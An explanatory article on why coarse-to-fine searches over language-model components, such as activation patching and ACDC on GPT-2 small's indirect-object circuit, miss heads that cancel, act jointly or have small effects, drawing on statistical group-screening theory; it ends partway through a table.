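# What coarse-to-fine search over model components systematically misses

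## How does a coarse-to-fine search through a model work?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers usually start with one behaviour of a language model, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and look for the parts that produce it. Even a small model has thousands of candidates, so they tend to test large blocks first and then look inside only the blocks that matter. This is called a coarse-to-fine search. It saves computation because the first few tests rule out most of the model, but researchers don't go back to what they ruled out, so they miss any relevant part they excluded by mistake.

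### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test bed, does this with 12 layers in sequence. At each token position, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so later layers use a running sum of everything before them. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model considers it as the next token.

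Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of 12 heads, which are the only components that move information between token positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions, and writes the mix into the stream at the current position. When much of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head attends to it. The MLP works on each position separately. Papers label a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

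These contributions add up, which matters for searching. The output of an attention layer is the sum of the outputs of its 12 heads, so a researcher can replace a whole layer's output, one head's output, or one head's output at a single token position with nearly the same few lines of code. A component is anything a researcher can alter on its own in this way.

### Ablation and patching

The simplest alteration is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how much worse the model gets. A crude way to do this is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This preserves information that is the same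 across those sentences, such as the fact that a head is outputting some name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

Activation patching is more selective. An activation is the set of numbers a component produces, and patching means overwriting it with the same component's activation from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", stores its activations, and then patches one of them into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Components that handle English grammar produce much the same numbers in both runs, so patching them changes little. The choice of the second prompt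 therefore determines what the experiment can detect.

The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising replaces a component's activation in the clean run with its activation from the corrupted run. If this breaks the behaviour, the component is necessary for it. Denoising does the reverse, and if the behaviour returns, the component is sufficient to restore it.

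Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply correct information. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one doesn't change it, because the other still supplies the information. Someone who patches in a single direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these two cases.

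### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about these searches comes from one small task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues named this the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They scored it with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

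Wang and colleagues then traced a circuit, a set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto the next token |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
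| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | produce the same signal by way of the token that the Previous Token Heads marked |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | pick up the repeat signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
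| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | contribute little until the Name Movers are gone, then take over |

The algorithm finds the names, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. When all heads outside the circuit are ablated, the remaining 26 keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues found most of these heads with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a component's influence on one chosen later component and leaves its other paths unchanged. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on back towards the input.

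### One search from start to finish

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, searches for the same circuit by denoising, mostly from coarse to fine. It makes a good template, with a few remarks on where a stricter search would discard more components.

The first step is to choose a pair of prompts. A clean prompt in the demo is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and its corrupted partner has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which reverses the right answer. There are eight prompts in all, each 15 tokens long. Whatever leads the model to expect a name at all works the same way on both prompts, so patching doesn't detect it, which is intended. Less obviously, patching also misses everything the model computes before the changed name, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and those computations are identical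 in the two runs. The Previous Token Heads contribute at such a position, so patching with this pair of prompts can't reveal what they do there.

Next comes the score. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, and the demo rescales the result $d$ of each patched run to

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d - (-3.55)}{3.55 - (-3.55)},$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. A patch that merely erased the model's preference between the names would score 0.5, which is worth remembering when a middling number turns up.

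The sweep over layers starts with the residual stream. The demo restores the clean stream at one layer and one position, measures recovery, and repeats this for all 180 combinations of 12 layers and 15 positions. In the early layers, only the second name matters. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last token, and no other position matters at any depth. Restoring the stream at some layer also restores everything that earlier layers contributed at that position, so this sweep shows where the information is but gives little evidence of which component computed it. The demo therefore patches the attention and MLP outputs of each layer separately. Early attention layers matter at the second name, and attention layers 7, 8 and 9 matter at the last token. Restoring attention layers 10 and 11 does not help. The MLPs hardly matter, apart from the one in the first layer.

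A strict search then keeps the layers with the strongest scores and drops the rest, along with every head in them, without testing any of those heads. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are spread across 11 of the 12 layers, and the four layers with the most circuit heads (5, 9, 10 and 11) contain only 16 of them. A search that keeps any four layers would therefore lose at least ten of the circuit's heads.

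The demo avoids that loss by patching all 144 heads, each across all positions, which is practical in a model this small. Ten heads stand out: 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 early on, the four S-Inhibition Heads in the middle, and 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 at the end. All ten belong to the published circuit. That is a good result for a few hundred runs, but it leaves out the circuit's other 16 heads, including the whole backup group, because this step drops every head whose own score is small. A different technique in the same notebook had already found one of the 16, head 9.6.

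Finally, the searcher patches each surviving head at one token at a time and discards the positions where the patch has no effect. Some searches fix the position before sweeping the heads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reruns the IOI search by sweeping the residual stream over 12 layers and 15 positions, then sweeping heads at the last token only. It recovers the three Name Movers and finds a strong negative effect for head 10.7, which it labels a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a Negative Name Mover. The sweep of heads misses the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads because they act at the second mention of the repeated name, not at the last token.

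Suppose a search keeps four layers and then six heads. It needs 12 runs to test the attention layers, 48 to test the heads in the four layers it kept, and 90 to test the six heads at each position, for a total of 150. Testing every head at every position would take 2,160. In practice, people repeat these steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes manual work as inspecting, guessing, intervening and refining until a stable, minimal circuit emerges. Repeating the steps can restore a discarded part, but only if somebody has a reason to test it again.

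### Automating the search, and estimating it

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC. The user fixes the size of the components beforehand, and ACDC prunes the connections between them without moving on to smaller components. The paper's graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections.

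ACDC starts with the complete graph $G$ and a working copy $H$. Beginning at the output and moving towards the input, it takes each connection $e$ in turn, replaces what flows through it with the corrupted value, and measures how far the output probabilities drift from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. If

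$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ that the user sets, the connection goes, permanently. ACDC is thus a greedy search: it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reopens it.

On the IOI task, one run took eight minutes on a single GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. It missed the Negative Name Movers. Conmy and colleagues recovered them with a much lower threshold, but the resulting graph had 443 connections and included heads that the published circuit does not contain, such as 9.2 and 11.11. It's hard to say whether those extra heads are errors, because Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits, which people assembled by hand, have probably missed things too.

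Automated path patching also uses a threshold. In the version that *APP* (2025) uses, heads with a large enough effect become the receivers for the next round, and the algorithm then examines their inputs. A head below the threshold is left out of the circuit, so the search also misses earlier heads that matter only through it.

Attribution patching attacks the cost of each test instead. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces those runs with a linear estimate. If $a$ is an activation and $m$ the score, the estimated effect of denoising $a$ is

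$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

with the slope $\partial m / \partial a$ taken in the corrupted run. Two forward runs supply the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, supplies every slope at once. GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling with 1,200 heads, would need 120,000 patched runs to cover each head at each position of a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching does it for about the cost of four, a 30,000-fold saving.

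Nanda concedes that this comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has to test everything. One can patch a head across all positions and then split only the important heads by position, or patch whole layers and then split only the important ones into heads. Nanda presents this coarse-to-fine shortcut as common sense. The linear estimate makes it less necessary by scoring every small component directly. The estimate is decent for the outputs of single heads but poor for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes too large a change for a linear approximation to be accurate. It also can't show how two components behave together, because it estimates each effect with everything else held fixed. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patching.

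### Why not test combinations?

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, calls causal tests of this kind the gold standard for finding where a model does something, and also computationally intensive. Testing components one at a time takes modest compute, but testing combinations takes far more because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 481 million sets of five.

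At an assumed hundred patched runs a second, testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take under two minutes, and testing every triple would take about 80 minutes. Compute time is therefore no reason to skip the pairs, at least on a handful of prompts. The sets of five would take about eight weeks. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, and searching all sets of that size is infeasible. In larger models, exhaustive search becomes impractical at smaller set sizes. The 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, for example, form about 20 trillion sets of five. Splitting heads by token position, or moving from heads to neurons, increases the number of sets further.

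### Three ways to lose a component

A coarse-to-fine search can miss a component because it tests that component as part of a group. Attention layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains head 10.0, a Name Mover, and head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover that pushes in the opposite direction. In TransformerLens's measurements, head 10.7's effect is strong enough that the layer as a whole lowers the score, so a search that keeps only helpful layers would discard head 10.0. Ranking layers by the absolute size of their effect would keep layer 10, but would still miss a layer whose opposing effects were equal. Testing individual heads from the start avoids the problem at the layer level.

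Searching over finer units doesn't reveal a component whose effect appears only in combination with others. Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time and found that removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm to the task. When they removed all the later MLPs together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. Removing eleven MLPs at once may also damage the model in ways that have little to do with this task, so the result doesn't show what each of them does. The same problem arises in denoising, which restores components instead of removing them. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model performs a comparison task, narrows its search from a sweep over layers and tokens to the heads of layer 14, and reports that patching a single head into a corrupted residual stream has almost no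 effect. The paper therefore restores the stream from layer 13 at the same position along with each head, since the sweep would otherwise have suggested that no head in the layer mattered.

A search can commit too early even when every test is accurate, because its result depends on the order of its decisions. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests the first head and removes it, because the second can still produce the output. The second head is now necessary, so ACDC keeps it, and the finished circuit contains only one of the two. Putting the first head back would not change the output, so the redundancy shows up only if someone also removes the second head. Order also mattered in a two-layer model trained on web pages, where ACDC found better circuits for continuing repeated text when it went through the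 heads of each layer in increasing numerical order.

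## What must be true for the search to lose nothing?

Statisticians have studied coarse-to-fine search since the 1940s under the name group screening. They use it to find the few inputs that matter in a chemical process, an engine or a computer simulation, where hundreds of inputs may be candidates and every test costs money. Their results carry over to language models because ablating a component or leaving it in place has the same mathematical form as setting an input to its low or high level. Statisticians have proved that the search loses nothing under certain conditions and measured what happens when those conditions fail.

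### Pooled blood tests

Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, described a cheaper way to test men called up for US military service for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole pool, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each man separately. If each pool holds $n$ men and a proportion $p$ of the population has the disease, the expected number of tests per man is

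$$C = \frac{1}{n} + 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The $1/n$ is each man's share of the pooled test. The rest is the chance that the pool contains at least one infected man, in which case everyone in it needs a second test. At a prevalence of 1%, pools of 11 cut the number of tests by 80%. At 30%, even the best pool size cuts it by only 1%, because most pools come back positive.

Apart from laboratory errors, this procedure misses nobody who is infected. The antigen that the test detects can only add to a pool, so one man's blood never cancels another's. Mixing healthy samples doesn't produce a positive. The test also works after great dilution, as Dorfman notes, so ten healthy samples don't hide an infected one. These properties follow from the chemistry of the blood test, and there is no comparable guarantee for the heads in an attention layer.

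Dilution matters more when the defect varies in degree. Dorfman's example is impurity in batches of a chemical, where a pool's impurity is the average of its members' and clean batches can hide a bad one. To let no bad batch through, an inspector has to retest every pool of $n$ batches whose impurity exceeds $1/n$ of the acceptable limit. Many of those retests are unnecessary, and a higher threshold would avoid some of them but could miss a bad batch. Ablating a layer adds up its heads' effects instead of averaging them, so the problem there is that many tiny effects can add up to a large one, rather than dilution.

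### From blood samples to experiments

In 1961 Watson extended the idea from people to factors, which are inputs that an experimenter can set high or low. The experimenter sets all the factors in a group high or low together, and looks inside the group only if that changes the outcome. Morris, in *An Overview of Group Factor Screening*, quotes Watson's seven assumptions. Four concern the factors: each has the same chance of mattering, independently of the rest; those that matter all have the same positive effect; none interact; and the experimenter knows in which direction each would act. The other three are practical: the groups are equal, random errors have a known and constant spread, and suitable test plans exist. Watson called the assumptions stringent but "not as limiting as they appear", and Morris agrees that the method often works when some of them fail.

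Morris gives an example with 50 factors in seven groups, where six of the factors matter. Three groups have clear total effects of 6, −4 and 3. The seventh group contains one factor with an effect of 3 and another with −2, so its total is only 1, which random error could easily hide. An experimenter who trusted the assumption that effects are positive and tested only for increases would also miss the group at −4. Following up all four groups finds the six factors in 40 runs, compared with 52 for a conventional design.

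A later method, sequential bifurcation, is closer still to a search from layers to heads. It starts with all the factors in one group and splits a group in half whenever its total effect exceeds a threshold. Bettonvil (1989), in *Sequential bifurcation*, assumes that the outcome is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_N x_N, \qquad \beta_i \ge 0,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if factor $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. If the effects in a group add up to no more than a threshold $\delta$, then no single one of them can exceed $\delta$, because none of the others is negative. The experimenter can therefore drop the whole group without risk. With 1,024 factors, Bettonvil's method needs at most 12 runs to find a single important factor and at most 65 to find eight.

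This argument holds even when many factors matter. Sequential bifurcation then needs more runs but still finds them all, while a search that keeps only a fixed number of layers can miss some. Bettonvil also assumes that random error is negligible. This is reasonable for patching because repeating a patch on the same prompt gives the same result, though results can still vary between prompts.

### Individual effects plus interactions

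Bettonvil's equation has no interactions, so it can't describe two heads that stand in for each other. A more general equation can. Let $r_i$ be 1 if a researcher removes component $i$ and 0 if it stays. The model's score is then exactly

$$f(r) = f_{\text{intact}} - \sum_i e_i r_i - \sum_{i<j} e_{ij}\, r_i r_j - \sum_{i<j<k} e_{ijk}\, r_i r_j r_k - \dots$$

Here $e_i$ is the individual effect of component $i$, meaning the drop in score from removing only that component. The pair term $e_{ij}$ is the interaction between components $i$ and $j$, meaning the drop from removing both minus their individual effects. Each term for a triple or larger set is the part of that set's drop that the terms for its smaller subsets don't explain. The expansion is exact. With eight heads it has 255 terms, which is enough to fit any pattern of scores. Additivity is the assumption that all terms after the first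 sum are negligible.

Removing layer $L$ alone sets $r$ to 1 for the heads in $L$ and to 0 for all others. The drop in score is

$$\Delta_L = \sum_{i \in L} e_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in L}} e_{ij} + \dots$$

An interaction between heads in different layers always includes an $r$ equal to zero, so it drops out of this sum. No test of a single layer can detect it, however precise. Testing one head at a time also removes the interactions within layers, leaving only $e_i$.

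Suppose a search keeps every layer whose effect exceeds some threshold in absolute size, and then every head in those layers whose effect does the same. It loses nothing important if three conditions hold:

1. Within each layer, the heads' individual effects have the same sign, and interactions inside the layer don't offset them.
2. Every head that takes part in an important interaction also has an important individual effect. Statisticians call this strong heredity.
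3. No important part of the behaviour comes from heads whose individual effects all fall below the threshold.

Additivity satisfies the second condition because it leaves no important interactions. *Testing the Assumptions of Sequential Bifurcation for Factor Screening* (2017) lists similar conditions: effects of known sign, heredity, and an outcome that a second-order polynomial describes well, which rules out interactions among three or more factors. The list has no counterpart to the third condition, because factor screening aims only to find factors that matter individually.

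### A model with eight heads

Consider an invented model with four layers, A to D, and two heads in each. A head's symbol equals 1 when the head is present and 0 when a researcher ablates it. The model's score on some task is

$$\text{score} = 3 + 3d_1 + 4\,(b_1 \text{ or } c_1) + 3a_1 - 3a_2.$$

Heads b2, c2 and d2 do nothing. Heads b1 and c1 are redundant, since either can supply the full 4 points. Head a1 raises the score by 3 and a2 lowers it by 3. The model scores 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 − 3 = 10 when intact and 3 with every head removed, so the heads together add 7 points.

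| What the researcher removes | Remaining score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 0 |
| Layer B | 10 | 0 |
| Layer C | 10 | 0 |
| Layer D | 7 | 3 |
| a1 alone | 7 | 3 |
| a2 alone | 13 | −3 |
| b1 alone | 10 | 0 |
| c1 alone | 10 | 0 |
| d1 alone | 7 | 3 |
| b1 and c1 together | 6 | 4 |
| All eight heads | 3 | 7 |

A search by layers keeps only layer D, looks inside it, and finds d1. The other four active heads sit in layers that it has already dropped. Testing all eight heads singly recovers a1 and a2, whose effects cancelled only because the layer test combined them. It still gives zero for b1 and c1. Rewriting the score in terms of removals shows why:

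$$\text{score} = 10 - 3r_{d1} - 3r_{a1} + 3r_{a2} - 4\,r_{b1} r_{c1}.$$

The individual effects add up to 3, and the joint effect is 7. The other 4 points come from the interaction between b1 and c1, the only one of the model's 28 pairs of heads that interacts. If b1 and c1 had been in the same layer, the layer test would have shown an effect of 4, and the search would have lost them one step later, when it tested the heads.

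A researcher who ablates everything except d1 gets a score of 6 instead of 10, and can tell that something is missing but not where to look. Keeping both d1 and b1 gives the full 10, so a check on the score alone would pass a circuit that leaves out three of the five active heads.

### How much cancellation costs

Experimenters can sometimes arrange for all effects to have the same sign. An engineer who knows that a hotter oven weakens a product can label the cooler setting "high", which makes the effect positive. Mauro and Smith (1982), in *The Performance of Two-Stage Group Screening in Factor Screening Experiments*, point out that assuming such knowledge is often unreasonable. For attention heads, we usually can't know the sign without testing the head, which is the work the search was supposed to save.

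Sanchez, Wan and Lucas (2005), in *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments*, measured how negative effects hurt the search on artificial problems with 7 to 511 factors. Effects ranged in size up to 5, and the share of negative ones varied. With no negative effects, a version of sequential bifurcation found practically every factor with an effect above 4. With a quarter of the effects negative, it found about 88% of these factors in the larger problems, and with three-eighths negative, about two-thirds. When half the effects were negative, it didn't find a single important factor in 5,800 trials. The total effect of the whole set was close to zero, so the search stopped almost immediately.

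The worst case is when effects cancel exactly over the whole set. Morris reports, from Mauro and Smith's calculations, that the loss is modest when active factors are rare and groups are small, because opposing effects then seldom fall in the same group. The loss grows as active factors become more common or groups get larger. A layer of 12 heads is a fairly large group by these standards, and opposing heads do share layers, as in layer 10 of GPT-2 small.

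As a remedy, Sanchez and colleagues propose estimating every sign first, with roughly one run per factor, and then searching the positive and negative factors separately. This found over 99% of the large effects in almost every setting, whatever the share of negative ones. For 511 factors, the first phase took 512 of about 17,400 runs. Attribution patching could roughly estimate the signs for a language model's heads with even less computation. A researcher could then group heads by sign instead of by layer. In the eight-head model, this would separate a1 from a2, but it wouldn't help with b1 and c1, which have no individual effect to estimate.

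### Effects that spread over many heads

Suppose each of the 12 heads in a layer contributes 0.25 to the score, and a researcher keeps anything with an effect above 0.5. The layer passes because its effect is 3, but every head then falls below the threshold, so the search finds the layer without finding any of the heads that produce its effect.

Bettonvil calls a group total of this kind a "false signal". Draguljić, Dean and colleagues, in *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions*, also treat it as a harmless error that the second stage corrects by discarding the small effects. That is right for an engineer who wants to know which single setting to change, but a researcher who wants to know how a model produces a behaviour would be wrong to discard the heads with small effects, because their combined effect in the eight-head model is as large as d1's.

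Drug researchers face the same problem when they pool compounds. *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology* warns that pooling can produce false positives when weak activities add up and false negatives when they oppose each other. A test on zebrafish larvae comes close to an example of weak activities adding up. In *Orthogonal Drug Pooling Enhances Phenotype-Based Discovery of Ocular Antiangiogenic Drugs in Zebrafish*, a pool of ten compounds produced a statistically significant 25% reduction in the number of certain blood vessels in the eye, while none of the ten had a significant effect alone. But one compound alone produced a 21% reduction, so the more likely explanation is a single moderate effect that narrowly missed significance when tested alone. Significance tests alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

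If the effects in a layer add up, the strongest of its 12 heads must contribute at least a twelfth of the total. Lowering the threshold to that level guarantees that at least one head passes, but the search may still miss the others. A better check is to ablate all the rejected heads together, which takes one extra run per layer. In the example above, the score would fall by 3.

### When heredity fails

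Heredity justifies looking for interactions only among the components that survive the first round. In *Forward screening and post-screening inference in factorial designs*, Shi, Wang and Ding (2023) say this strategy is popular because it is simple and needs little computation. They prove that it can select exactly the right effects as the amount of data grows, but only under strong conditions, and they concede that perfect screening may be "too much to hope for in practice".

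Draguljić and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that strong heredity fails "quite frequently" in real applications, and cite three publications, including a study of cold starts at Jaguar Cars and one of friction in motor oil at the chemical company Lubrizol. They give no failure rate, and an engine is very different from a transformer. Their evidence is a good reason to check for heredity in a language model, but we can't use it to estimate how often heredity fails there.

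Even a low failure rate could matter because there are so many pairs of components. In their simulations, Draguljić and colleagues gave two individually inactive factors a 0.5% chance of interacting. If ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had individual effects, the other 134 would form 8,911 pairs. At the same rate, about 45 of those pairs would interact without either head showing any effect alone. The 0.5% is an assumption from industrial statistics, so the 45 only illustrates the scale.

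Interactions can also distort the results for factors that have individual effects. Shen and Wan (2005), in *Controlled Sequential Factorial Design for Simulation Factor Screening*, ran sequential bifurcation 1,000 times on ten simulated factors, three pairs of which interacted. With little random noise, the method classified one factor as important every time, although its effect was too small to count, and always missed another whose effect was well above the lower threshold. These errors occurred because the group totals included the effects of the interactions.

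Whether heredity holds also depends on how one defines an individual effect. Shen and Wan follow the usual statistical definition, which averages a factor's effect over all settings of the other factors. In the eight-head model, b1 adds 4 points when c1 is absent and nothing when c1 is present, so its average effect is 2, and heredity holds. Ablation in the same model measures b1's effect only with everything else in place, where it is zero, so heredity fails.

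A possible partial fix is to run tests in mirror-image pairs, in which every factor that is on in one run is off in the other. Morris explains that this prevents pairwise interactions from distorting individual effects. The mirror image of ablating one layer is restoring that layer alone in a model with everything else ablated. For layers A to D, restoring gives effects of 0, 4, 4 and 3. Averaging these with the ablation results gives 0, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to the full 7 points, and the search keeps layers B and C.

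Testing components both by removing them and by restoring them can still fail when redundancy and dependence occur together. Suppose a behaviour needs either heads p1 and p2 together or heads q1 and q2 together. Removing p1 alone changes nothing, because q1 and q2 still produce the behaviour. Restoring p1 alone also changes nothing, because p2 is absent. By symmetry, the same is true of the other three heads.

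### Testing interactions between groups

Draguljić and colleagues prefer to include interactions in the first stage of the search. They use a procedure by Lewis and Dean (2001), which estimates an effect for each group and an interaction for each pair of groups. A group goes forward if it has an effect of its own or interacts with another group. In Morris's example, 20 factors form five groups of four, and 16 runs are enough to estimate all five group effects and all ten interactions.

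For the eight-head model, this means six extra tests, one for each pair of layers. Ablating layers B and C together lowers the score by 4, although the separate tests predicted no change. The search therefore keeps both layers, and testing the four pairs that combine a head from B with a head from C identifies b1 and c1. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of attention layers, so the same step would add very little computation to a search there.

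On simulated problems with 10 to 20 factors, Draguljić and colleagues found that this kind of group screening, with a suitable statistical analysis, did slightly better overall than single-stage designs that tested individual factors. Every method they tried was worse at finding interactions than at finding individual effects. They attributed this to their assumption that the direction of each individual effect was known, while interactions could be positive or negative. The interaction between two groups is a sum over all the pairs of members it covers, so opposing interactions can cancel, just as opposing effects can.

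Testing pairs of layers wouldn't recover everything in the eight-head model either. Heads a1 and a2 cancel inside layer A and interact with nothing else, so layer A would still show no effect. And if layer D contained a third head that could supply the same 4 points as b1 and c1, ablating any two of the three layers would leave one of these heads in place. Every pair of layers would show an interaction of zero, and only ablating all three together would show that these heads matter.

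## Why do components' individual scores fail to predict their joint effect?

In the eight-head model, b1 and c1 had individual effects of zero because either could replace the other. In real transformers, individual scores fail to add up to the joint effect for a more general reason. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a patching score depends on both the component and the state of the rest of the model during the test. Noising and denoising put the rest of the model in different states, so they can give the same head very different scores. Neither set of scores determines the effect of altering several heads together.

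### The same swap against two backgrounds

Let $h$ be an attention head's output on the clean prompt and $h'$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The head adds its output to the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything else in the stream at that point the bypass, which consists of the stream from before the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Let $r$ be the bypass on the clean prompt and $r'$ the bypass on the corrupted one. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the later layers apply to the sum of the head's output and the bypass to produce a score. Combining either $h$ or $h'$ with either $r$ or $r'$ gives four possible runs.

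| Run | Bypass | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | clean | clean | $\Psi(r+h)$ |
| Noising the head | clean | corrupted | $\Psi(r+h')$ |
| Denoising the head | corrupted | clean | $\Psi(r'+h)$ |
| Corrupted prompt | corrupted | corrupted | $\Psi(r'+h')$ |

The noising effect is the first score minus the second, and the denoising effect is the third minus the fourth. Both compare $h$ with $h'$. The only difference is whether the bypass is clean or corrupted at the time. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

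$$\text{INT} = \big[\Psi(r+h) - \Psi(r+h')\big] - \big[\Psi(r'+h) - \Psi(r'+h')\big],$$

so the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus INT. This is plain algebra and needs no assumption about the model.

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In its terms, the denoising effect is the "pure indirect effect", which is the effect of changing the head while the rest of the model stays the same. INT is the "mediated interaction", which is how much that effect grows or shrinks when the rest of the model gets the clean prompt too. The total gap between the clean and corrupted scores is the sum of the head's pure effect, the bypass's pure effect, and INT. INT depends on the head and the bypass together, but noising counts all of it as part of the head's effect.

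The INT term can be larger than the effect it is mixed with. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, denoising Name Mover Head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, so INT is −2.281. For Induction Head 5.5, denoising gives 0.020 and noising gives 1.082. A researcher would therefore conclude that 5.5 matters nearly four times as much as 9.9 if they relied on noising, but less than a hundredth as much if they relied on denoising.

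"Pure" does not mean "correct" here, because denoising measures a head while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt, and some heads have no useful effect under that condition.

### Why a transformer always has room for interaction

The residual stream entering each transformer layer both feeds the layer's components and continues around them, so changing the prompt changes what both routes carry. Statisticians call a variable that feeds two routes like this a recanting witness, and they have known since 2005 that standard experiments cannot generally isolate the effect along one route when such a variable exists.

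A bypass produces an interaction only if the later layers are nonlinear. If they only added up what they received, the head's contribution would be the same whatever the bypass carried, and INT would be zero. They are nonlinear because attention multiplies quantities from the stream together, MLPs apply nonlinear functions to it, and a normalisation step before each of them divides the stream by its overall size.

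Suppose a head writes a number $x$ into the stream, the bypass carries a number $y$, and a later layer outputs $xy$. Both numbers are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Denoising the head changes the output from 0 × 0 to 1 × 0, so it has no effect. Noising the head changes the output from 1 × 1 to 0 × 1, an effect of 1. INT is therefore 1. If the clean values were both 2, INT would be 4, because here it equals the change in $x$ times the change in $y$.

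The general result has the same form. Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the change in the head's output between prompts, and $\delta_B = r - r'$ the change in the bypass. Imagine moving the head gradually from its corrupted to its clean output. Denoising measures the total rise in score along that path with the bypass corrupted, and noising measures it with the bypass clean. INT is the difference between the two rises, so it depends on how the slope along the path changes as the bypass moves. That is a second derivative, and averaging it over all intermediate positions gives

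$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the averaged matrix of second derivatives, which describes how curved the later layers are. The maximum covers every position between the four runs. INT can be large only if the head's output and the bypass both change a lot and the later layers curve strongly in between. Even then, INT may be small, because the curvature may lie in directions in which neither change has a component.

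Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on six IOI heads with different functions, gradually moving each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the activation had moved. INT was negative for Name Mover 9.9 and positive for S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

### What the choice of prompts does to the scores

A coarse-to-fine search mostly uses scores to rank components, so an interaction that changed every score but not the order would do little harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the two rankings of attention heads agree. They used exact patching throughout, so errors in a linear estimate don't affect the results. The results for GPT-2 small depend heavily on how different the two prompts are.

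| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one noun changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
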